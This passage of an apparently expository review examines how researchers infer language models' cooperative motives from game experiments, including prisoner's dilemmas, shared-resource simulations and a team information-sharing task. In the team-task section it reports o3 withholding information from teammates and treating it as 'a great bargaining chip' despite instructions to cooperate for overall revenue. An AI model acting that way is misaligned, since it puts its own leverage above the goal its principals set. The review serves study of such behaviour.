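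The penalties, the interrogation story and the personas could also matter. Model size is a less likely explanation, since both experiments mixed small and large models. Running both prompts on the same models and scales, with and without reasoning, would separate most of these explanations. It would also be cheap, since Han and colleagues spent between $4 and $67 per model on 2,000 games.

### How large a payoff effect has to be

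If changes that don't affect the incentives can shift cooperation this much, an experimenter needs to know roughly how large an effect must be to count as evidence about motivation. The two rescaling papers provide several comparisons.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Change in cooperation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same four conditions run again) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 to 3.8 |
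| Three decimal places instead of two | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 and 1.1 |
| The scale of all payoffs | Five models | 8 to 64 |
| "Different" in place of "similar", with the score reversed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 70 |
| "Different" in place of "similar", with the score reversed | Gemma 4 31B | up to 100 |

Repeating an experiment gives the most lenient standard, which is too lenient because it leaves out variation that depends on the prompt. Gemma 4 31B always defected when told that the other player was 10% different and always cooperated when told that the player was 90% similar, though the two descriptions should mean the same thing. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

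A stricter standard is to rescale the payoffs of the game in question and require any effect of T, S or δ to be larger than the effect of rescaling. In Han and colleagues' game, the effect would have to exceed 8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 points for Grok 4.20, so few results for Grok would count. This is somewhat too strict for comparing two conditions, because the difference between the highest and lowest of ten averages is usually larger than the difference between two of them. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with at least one other wording, because a response to incentives that appears in only one wording isn't much evidence of a stable motive.

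The effect of the extra points on Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro is large enough to pass. At 40% similarity, for example, both models went from mostly defecting to cooperating nearly every time, while multiplying all the payoffs by 10 had no such effect. But Gemma's reaction to the word "different" suggests that its response to payoffs may also depend on wording.

### Making another round less likely

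Changing the chance of another round should affect how a self-interested model plays, at least if the change crosses a threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in tournaments that use the payoffs of Ann's game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Twenty-four players met in pairs. There were two players of each kind, with ten kinds of simple program, such as tit-for-tat, and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. After each of five phases, higher-scoring kinds became more numerous and lower-scoring kinds could disappear.

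Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round, and the history of the match. The researchers told them to maximise their own score and explain their choice. The last four columns show how often each model cooperated, in percent.

| Chance of ending | δ | SizeBAD | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
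| 10% | 0.9 | 0.06 | 81 | 63 | 88 | 85 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 80 | 47 | 87 | 77 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1 | – | – | 96 | 2 |

With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5 and risk dominant when δ is at least 0.6. In the first two rows, δ is above both thresholds. In the last row, δ is 0.25, which is below both, so a self-interested player should defect even when certain of facing Grim.

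Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as a competent, self-interested player should. Its cooperation fell from 77% to 2%, a much larger change than any effect of rescaling above. Two other language models classified a sample of its explanations, and nearly all of those at δ = 0.25 referred to the game's likely length. The smaller fall from 85% to 77% is less convincing, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

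GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose from 87% to 96% when games were shortened to an average of 1.33 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it became a nearly pure cooperator, but the rate could have risen without the model becoming more cooperative. In both conditions with longer games, it cooperated more than 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and less than 20% of the time after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. In the shortest games, about three quarters of all moves are first moves, so the model rarely has a defection to punish. A change of opponents alone could also produce a difference this large. In another tournament, where games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the model faced mostly other language models and Payne and Alloui-Cros's strongest program, and it also cooperated 96% of the time.

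The safer conclusion is that GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation when cooperating was no longer advantageous. This result rests on only 194 decisions, since the model died out after the second phase. Comparing only first moves would avoid retaliation as a confound. Giving every model the same opponents would also help, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, where models play against 13 fixed strategies.

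### Repetition without a response to δ

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also varied δ, but only between 0.7 and 0.9. They paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, in every combination. They repeated each pairing three times and told the models to maximise their own points.

The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each act of cooperation adds one point to the pair's total. The average payoff per player per round is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate, and subtracting 1 from a reported average gives the approximate cooperation rate.

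| Condition | One round only | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | 10 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| New partner every round, whose own past games are visible | – | 54 | 41 | 32 |

The 10% cooperation rate in one-round games came mostly from GPT-4o, because the newer models defected almost every time. Repeating the game with the same partner raised average cooperation to around 80%. The models evidently don't cooperate unconditionally, and their explanations mostly refer to their own payoff and equilibrium play.

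Tewolde and colleagues describe cooperation between fixed partners as insensitive to δ. This may not be a failure to respond to incentives, because all three values tested (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) favour cooperation. With g = ℓ = 1, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and risk dominant from δ = 0.67. SizeBAD falls from 0.43 to 0.11 as δ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but a player already confident that its partner will reciprocate should cooperate at all three values. The dip in cooperation at 0.8 is probably noise. Testing whether these models respond to δ itself or only to being told that the game repeats would require a δ below 0.5.

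When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less as δ rose, the opposite of what the incentives suggest. This may be because a higher δ means longer games, which leave more time for defection to spread. The models defected 80–100% of the time when their partner had defected in the previous round.

People respond more clearly to δ, but only after practice. Judging by the experienced participants in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, this fall in SizeBAD would make cooperation about 35 points higher at δ = 0.9 than at δ = 0.7. A language model that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones may behave more like the beginners, who barely reacted to δ.

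*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compares Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 with the participants in an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The models were more inclined to cooperate overall. When the incentives discouraged cooperation, most people always defected, while the models defected most of the time but tended to cooperate in the first round. Cooperating at the start may reflect a friendlier disposition, but it may also be what a player does before learning that defecting earns more.

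### What an unresponsive cooperator may be

A model that keeps cooperating as the incentives change could have a firm cooperative disposition. GPT-4o mini is a possible case, since it still opened with cooperation at δ = 0.25. But it usually retaliated after a defector exploited it, and it gave strategic reasons for cooperating. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game continued. This looks more like self-interested reasoning without a payoff calculation than concern for the other player. Asking the model to calculate the expected payoffs before choosing would help distinguish the two. If it then defected, it had probably neglected the payoffs before, whereas continued cooperation would strengthen the case for a disposition.

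Training may instead have given a model a habit of choosing whatever looks cooperative. The best evidence is the collective-risk game described at the beginning, in which most models contributed even when the risk was zero. Several of them could identify the better-paying strategy, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the game.

Another kind of habit is repeating one's own last move. All five of Han and colleagues' models did this more than they responded to their partner's last move. The difference was large for Qwen3 and small for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the analysis combines players with different personas. If one player's persona leads it to cooperate throughout and another's leads it to defect throughout, both will seem to be repeating themselves out of habit.

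Some models may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and recall how people usually play it or what experts recommend. When Kundu and colleagues described the outcomes only by rank, the models filled in payoffs, usually the standard ones. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* calls the actions blue and yellow to try to keep models from recognising the game.

In this 2026 study, open models from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families play 100 rounds. The payoffs are still 4, 3, 1 and 0, which a model might recognise even if the actions are renamed. The prompt also describes the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which invites imperfect play. A better test would keep the familiar story and layout but change the payoffs so that the game is no longer a dilemma. A model that relies on recall would still play the same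 way.

GPT-4o's behaviour shows that steady cooperation can also come from a mistake. It cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, and in Kundu and colleagues' experiment its cooperation rose only slowly with similarity. In some of its explanations, it correctly worked out that one action was always better, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable is useful in a game like rock-paper-scissors, but it only loses points in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

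A model can ignore a change in payoffs without being confused or inflexible. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, with and without the extra points, on the grounds that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. That remained true under every change, so a self-interested player who treats the other's choice as independent of its own should have ignored them all.

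## Language models sharing a resource that regrows

A prompt can list the payoff for every outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. When several players harvest a shared resource that regrows, the payoff from taking more depends on what everyone takes for months afterwards, and a model has to work that out itself. Experimenters can still vary the payoffs across a range by changing how fast the resource regrows or how large it can get. But a model that uses up the resource may be greedy, impatient or bad at forecasting.

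### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. A full game lasts twelve months.

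If the lake holds S tons and the group catches H, next month's stock is 2(S − H), up to the limit. It stays the same when

2(S − H) = S, which means H = S/2.

A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. Suppose each agent takes 12 instead.

| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left over | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
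| 3 | 40 | 40 (all that is left) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, whereas taking 10 a month would have brought 120 over the year.

Even so, a selfish agent can gain by taking slightly more than its share. If Ann catches 11 tons while the others catch 10 each, the lake starts the next month with 98 tons, and the group must catch 2 tons less to refill it. If all five share this cut equally, Ann gives up 0.4 tons and is still 0.6 ahead, while the others lose 1.6 in total. She would need a welfare weight α of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 to hold back. But if the group delays the cut, the amount it must give up doubles each month, to 4 tons and then 8. Ann's fifth of 8 tons is 1.6, more than the extra ton she caught. Restraint can therefore come from concern for others or from looking a few months ahead.

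### Which models kept the lake alive

Piatti and colleagues used three stories with the same arithmetic, about a lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models in the main comparison never did. Four of them, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, used up everything in the first month of every run, before they could talk. These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

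Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor forecasting. When they asked models individually how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and a model's score on this test closely predicted how long its group survived. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that forecasting in particular made the difference.

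They also told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month, a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Groups given this hint survived four months longer on average. Besides seeming to appeal to conscience, the hint gives the agents the sustainable limit, which would help even a selfish agent that couldn't calculate it.

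A reproduction supports the second reading. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the lake version three times for each of twelve models. Without the hint, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived every run, while the other nine collapsed within about two months. With the hint, four of those nine survived every run. GPT-4o had survived without the hint by catching little, and the hint raised its catch for the year from 71 to 116 tons per agent, which an appeal to conscience alone should hardly do.

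Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which housemates must remove trash before the house becomes unlivable. Eight models that had failed with fish played it, and five survived every run. The researchers suggest the models may have been more averse to losses than attracted by gains. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they hadn't done with fish. Another possibility is that the models tend to name large amounts, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean. In any case, these models did not fail with fish because of a general inability to look after something they shared.

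Some newer models do well even without talking. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) mainly studies unequal power, but its baseline has four equal agents sharing a pool of $120 that doubles each round. Five of the six models in the main comparison survived all twelve rounds in every run, and the sixth, o4-mini, did so in 40% of runs. However, the temptation to take more is much weaker than in GovSim, because an agent earns only $1 for every $3 it takes and also receives a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. Taking $3 gains the agent 25 cents in that round and costs the other three $2.25 between them, so an α of 0.11 is enough for restraint.

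### The same arithmetic without conversation

Piatti and colleagues found that agents who couldn't talk overused the resource 22% more. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, kept GovSim's arithmetic and its three stories but removed the conversation and the hint. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each tried to maximise their own long-run harvest and could see what everyone had taken in earlier rounds. The researchers varied only the instructions on how to reason. The table gives the average percentage of the twelve rounds that the resource survived.

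| Reasoning instructions | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| Predict the others, then respond | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Work out how to divide the task from the shared situation | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

Since the payoffs are the same in every column, the differences between stories come from how the model handles each one. Piatti and colleagues also found the lake easiest, possibly because it involves only fish, while the pasture requires reasoning about both sheep and grass.

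The first-round choices in the pasture help explain the failures. With the first set of instructions, many agents asked for half the grass, which would be exactly right for a shepherd grazing alone because the other half would grow back to a full pasture. But five agents can't each take half. With the second set, agents expected the others to graze heavily and tried to take the grass before they did. A selfish agent with that expectation may well be right to do so, because there is little point in saving grass that others will take. An agent could fail to account for the number of users or misjudge their behaviour without being unusually greedy.

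The third set of instructions raised average survival from 27% to 85% without changing the agents' stated aim. This is good evidence that the model could manage the resource, but weaker evidence that its motivation stayed the same, since instructions about dividing a task may encourage agents to think of themselves as a team. In most rounds these agents divided the sustainable half of the resource among themselves, but occasionally they mistakenly divided all of it, and one such round can destroy the resource however well the agents reason in the others. When Yuan and colleagues extended the games to 120 rounds, half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12.

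### Slower renewal in an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) changes only how fast the resource renews itself. Four copies of the same model play households that produce electricity by day and use it at night. Each household has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can switch off. It can store its surplus in its own battery or add it to a shared reserve. At night it can request whatever its battery doesn't cover from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, the households buy expensive electricity from the grid. After using their daytime surplus, the four households still need 4 × (10 − 7.25) = 11 kWh a night.

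The agents were told to protect their own supply for as long as the run lasted. They couldn't communicate or see each other's choices, and they weren't told that a run had 24 rounds.

The reserve follows a logistic rule. With S kWh in a reserve of capacity K, the daily renewal is

rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the regeneration rate. Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full. Its slope is r(1 − 2S/K), which is zero at S = K/2, so renewal peaks when the reserve is half full. The peak is

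r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4.

The capacity is 60 kWh, so peak renewal is 15r. This is 10.0 kWh at r = 0.667 and 9.17 kWh at r = 0.611, both below the 11 kWh the households need. The ratios of demand to peak renewal are therefore 1.1 and 1.2.

The researchers ran each model ten times in each condition, starting with the reserve half full. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below half full, as a fraction of the half-full level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

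| Regeneration rate r | Peak renewal (kWh) | Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 13.75 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.733 | 11.00 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.667 | 10.00 | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 0.611 | 9.17 | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve up to a ratio of 1.0 and drained it beyond that. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents bought more than 90% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, because they had protected their early supply at the expense of their later supply.

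The households could have avoided this with a small sacrifice. At a ratio of 1.2, they needed 1.83 kWh more than the reserve could renew at its peak. If each had switched off 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh, the reserve could have stayed about half full, ignoring the slow wear on its capacity.

The condition with a ratio of 0.8 is a negative control without scarcity, the suspected cause. If the models had drained the reserve there too, the wording of the prompt or the available actions might have been the cause. But the control can't show that a model would hold back when necessary, because with so much renewal, even agents that request everything they need and never save keep the reserve more than half full. The change beyond 1.0 could come entirely from the reserve, without any change in how the agents behave.

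### What patient, selfish agents would do

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the depletion was avoidable. Both count a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off, and both discount later rounds by a factor γ. In the planner benchmark, one decision-maker chooses a common policy that is best for all four households together. In the open-access benchmark, each household chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do.

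At γ = 0.95, both benchmarks have a reserve gap of zero at all four ratios. The planner's result shows that the households could have sustained the reserve, and the open-access result shows that they could have done so without caring about each other, as long as they cared enough about their own future. At γ = 0.90, selfish households drain the reserve at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. A shortage 14 rounds away counts for 49% as much as a shortage tonight when γ is 0.95, but only 23% when it is 0.90.

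The benchmarks are limited to fixed policies, in which each household contributes, switches off and requests the same fractions every round. The search accepts a solution if no household can find an improvement of more than about 5%. The open-access calculation also finds only one approximate equilibrium. There could be another in which everyone drains the reserve because they expect the others to, much as always defecting is an equilibrium for both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

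### Greed, impatience or poor forecasting?

Hoarding can't explain the depletion, because the rules capped each request at what the household still needed that night. At a ratio of 1.2, requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal across the three models, or about 11.1 kWh, almost exactly the 11 kWh the households lacked. Gemini's requests were higher, at 1.48 times peak renewal, but it could request that much only by keeping some of its surplus out of its own battery. If it put that surplus into the reserve, it drained less than it requested.

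The agents also had no instruction to look after one another, so a selfish agent might reasonably leave it to the others to conserve the resource. But the agents did badly even at their own task, which was to protect their supply for the whole run.

The researchers compare the models to impatient optimisers because the reserve gaps resemble those of selfish households with γ between 0.90 and 0.92. They don't claim to have measured the models' discounting, and acknowledge that limited planning, partial understanding of renewal and failure to coordinate could all produce the same result.

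Their data do allow a further check, using a rule by which a household stores all its surplus, never switches anything off and requests everything it still needs. The table compares the reserve gaps this rule produces under the published equations with Grok-4.3's gaps and the open-access benchmark. The last row is an additional test in which renewal is faster (r = 0.90) but demand is also higher (16.2 kWh), so the ratio stays at 1.2.

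| Condition | Never save | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, γ = 0.90 | Selfish, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.2, faster renewal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the first two rows, impatience and never saving predict the same thing. In the last row, a selfish household with γ = 0.90 would save much more, because saving brings benefits sooner when the reserve renews faster, but Grok's gap matches the rule of never saving. Grok probably met each night's needs without considering the future at all, rather than considering it and giving it little weight. A discount factor of 0.90 doesn't explain the behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3.1-flash-lite either, since both had gaps of 0.63 in this test.

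The prompt may have encouraged this. It listed switching off demand among the things to limit, and it described renewal as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". An agent could wrongly conclude from this description that a nearly empty reserve refills fastest. Renewal falls once the reserve is less than half full, and the reserve started at exactly half. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone, but the agents saw only the current state each round, so they couldn't learn the renewal pattern from earlier rounds.

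At a ratio of 1.2, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. The goal and prompt stayed the same, so much of Gemini's failure was probably due to poor planning. Greater effort made no statistically significant difference to GPT's gap (0.394 to 0.463) or Grok's (0.576 to 0.581).

Two further conditions would help to separate the explanations. The first would give the agents the full renewal formula. If they then saved, they had probably misunderstood the reserve before. The second would have a single agent run all four households, which removes any conflict of interest and any doubt about what the others will do. If that agent still drained the reserve, neither greed nor distrust could be the reason. Perolat and colleagues used a lone reinforcement learner as a similar control.

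### When the lake can't feed everyone

An experimenter can also change how much the resource can hold. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adapts GovSim so that each of five agents needs 7 fish a round, or 35 in total. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and leaves the game for good when these run out. The lake's capacity follows one of three paths. Eight models each played five runs per condition, some of them with the power to propose, vote on and enforce rules written as code. The last two columns give the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

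| Capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Can the catch feed all five? | Without rule-making | With rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | Easily | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | Only if they save early and waste nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | No | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The three rows support different conclusions about motivation. In the first, each round had 15 fish to spare, so the failures reflect the agents' choices or their ability to coordinate. In the second, the average supply over the whole game was exactly 35 a round, and a single careless harvest could starve someone. In the third, no amount of restraint could feed all five agents, so starvation is not evidence of greed. The gain from rule-making in the first row is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

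At the lowest capacity, the group could still avoid starvation by removing a member, because 28 fish are enough for four. The agents often proposed laws to do this but voted nearly all of them down, so they were unwilling to adopt a remedy they could think of. With extended reasoning, they completed the game without starvation in 27.5% of runs, each time by reducing their numbers.

Rehm also tried giving the group a shared treasury of 100 fish at the start. At the lowest capacity, the catch falls 7 fish short each round, or at most 84 over twelve rounds, so the treasury could have covered the whole shortage if the agents fished sustainably and voted to share it. They avoided starvation in 27.5% of these runs too, almost always with all five members still in the group. Feeding everyone was now possible, so the failures in the remaining runs were due to the agents, who may have been unwilling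 to share, overfished, or failed to agree on a workable rule in time.

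## Control games with no conflict of interest

To find out whether Rehm's agents were unwilling to share their treasury or unable to organise the sharing, an experimenter could give them a version of the task in which cooperating also serves each agent's own interest. Selfishness can't explain a failure in that version, and whatever causes it may also cause failures when interests conflict.

### A matched pair of games

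The control should keep the rules, buttons and wording of Ann's game and change only the payoffs. Paying each player half of the joint total does this but lowers the stakes. If the stranger presses C, pressing the wrong button costs a selfish Ann $2 in the original game and only 50 cents in the control, so she may be more careless in the control. A mirror-image control keeps the stakes the same by leaving R and P unchanged and replacing T with 2R − T and S with 2P − S. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

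| Game | Both press C | Only Ann presses C | Only Ann presses D | Both press D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Mirror image | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, Ann earns $2 more by pressing D if the stranger presses C, and $1 more if he presses D. In the mirror image, she earns $2 and $1 more by pressing C, so she should press C if she is selfish. The normalised gain and loss change sign, from g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 to g = −1 and ℓ = −0.5. A competitive player should also press C in the mirror image, because a lone cooperator now finishes ahead of the other player. Researchers using this control therefore won't mistake envy for confusion, as they can with the half-total version.

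| Mirror image | Original | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Concern for others, a hope of future gain if the game repeats, or a habit of pressing C |
| Cooperates | Defects | The conflict of interest made the difference, through selfishness or doubt about the other player |
| Defects | Defects | A habit of pressing D or a misunderstanding, so the defection in the original game says little about motive |
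| Defects | Cooperates | A misreading of the payoffs, such as taking rewards for penalties |

Most agents don't make the same choice every time, so the experimenter has to compare rates. Suppose Ann presses C in 85% of the control games, and the other 15% are mistakes. A mistake lowers a selfish player's payoff by the same amount in both games, so a selfish Ann who slips equally often would press C by accident in about 15% of the original games. Cooperating at that rate would be no sign of kindness, but if she cooperates in 45% of them, mistakes don't explain the other 30 percentage points.

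Swapping the buttons in some games, so that pressing D is best for everyone, would expose an agent that always presses C. The collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues has a similar check, in addition to its zero-risk condition. Once the pool has reached its target, or can no longer reach it, contributing only loses money. The researchers gave each model five scripted partners who always contributed either the maximum or nothing, so any contribution by the model was a loss. None of the five models consistently held back, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

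The mirror image also meets a stricter standard than some definitions of "no conflict" require. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) counts a game as "no-conflict" if both players most prefer the same outcome, as in 21 of Rapoport and Guyer's 78 games. These include the stag hunt, where a player who doubts the other may still defect.

### A team task in which helping is free

Yadav and colleagues ran ten copies of a model as agents in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Submitting a task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it. A public directory shows which agents hold which pieces. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and cooperate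 with the others.

A perfect team can request and receive the missing pieces in one round and submit the tasks in the next. That makes 10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because the pieces gradually spread through the team and some tasks took less time.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece, and the agents had to answer the requests and submit their tasks. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to make the requests and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling, averaged over five runs.

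| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Yadav and colleagues treat the middle column of results as a measure of cooperation and the last column as a measure of competence. By that reading, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but didn't share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. Baseline performance had almost no correlation with the models' general ability (0.16), though eight models are too few to be sure.

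The agents also wrote down private thoughts each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the instructions didn't mention trading, so it evidently understood that other agents wanted its information. However, a keyword search is crude, and the thoughts a model writes down may not determine its choices.

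Finally, the researchers tried three changes. The first added an explicit protocol to the prompt: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus for sending | Less information |
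|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the idea that o3 had lacked a reason to share. The protocol helped GPT-5-mini most, although that model had also seemed unwilling rather than unable to share. Since the protocol tells agents both to ask and to send, either instruction could have produced the gain. The third change, hiding the revenues, is even harder to interpret because it may have made the agents less competitive but also shortened the prompt.

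#### What a selfish agent would do

The agents' interests coincide only if they adopt the goal in the prompt. An agent's own revenue depends on the tasks it submits, and sending information doesn't change it. An agent with any positive welfare weight α should send information, and an agent with a negative one should withhold it. A purely selfish agent has no direct reason to do either, and might even gain by withholding if the others were willing to trade. A selfish agent that ignored the prompt's goal could therefore fail this task without misunderstanding anything, which isn't true of a strict common-interest game.

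The bonus brings the game closer to one with no conflict of interest. An agent earns $1,000 for sending a single piece, as much as it would receive from a completed task if the ten agents split all revenue equally. This gives a selfish agent a clear reason to share everything. Yet o3's teams completed only 100 tasks, or 49% of the ceiling, compared with 95% when a program answered requests for them. Indifference can't explain that gap. The agents may have kept bargaining out of habit, or found it difficult to answer requests even when they had reason to.

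#### Unwilling or overloaded?

Difficulty is a particularly plausible explanation for o3-mini. At baseline it answered 95% of requests and its teams reached half the ceiling. When a program made the requests, the teams fell to 17%, although the incentives were the same. It would be odd for a model to become selfish because a program had taken over the asking. (The 95% is somewhat uncertain, since the paper also gives a figure of 71% for what appear to be the same runs.)

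With requests automated, o3-mini still answered 77% of them. But it submitted only 61% of its ready tasks, down from 95%, and an agent that doesn't submit its own finished task loses money for itself as well as the team. Messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private thoughts contained phrases about withholding or leverage, even though the runs in that analysis averaged just 27 tasks.

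It may have received more requests than it could handle. An agent with two new tasks lacks about seven of the eight pieces, so each agent would receive about seven automated requests in the first round. Later rounds could bring more, as unanswered requests were repeated and more agents held each piece. Every answer had to give the exact recipient, piece and value in a strict data format. Missed requests also compound, because a task needs four pieces. If each piece arrives independently, a drop in the response rate from 95% to 77% cuts the chance of getting all four from 81% (0.95⁴) to 35% (0.77⁴).

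A low response rate doesn't necessarily show unwillingness either. With the explicit protocol, DeepSeek-R1's teams answered only 57% of requests but reached 82% of the ceiling. Many of the unanswered requests were probably redundant, because several agents held the same piece.

The case for unwillingness is therefore much stronger for o3, which wrote openly about bargaining, than for o3-mini. Showing an agent one request at a time, in a short prompt, would help distinguish unwillingness from overload. If o3-mini then sent the piece almost every time, overload would be the better explanation.

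### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso compares 25 models from seven companies across 38 games. In most games, the models knew there would be ten rounds, and the options were labeled with neutral letters. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed greatly between versions, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

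Affonso concludes that the models have similar strategic competence but different dispositions. That may be right, but the coordination games are not matched controls for the cooperation games. The coordination score is the share of rounds in which both players chose the same option. One of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so competent play produces a match only half the time. In the two stag hunts, players who hunt hares in every round count as perfectly coordinated without ever cooperating. Models that behave quite differently could therefore get similar scores.

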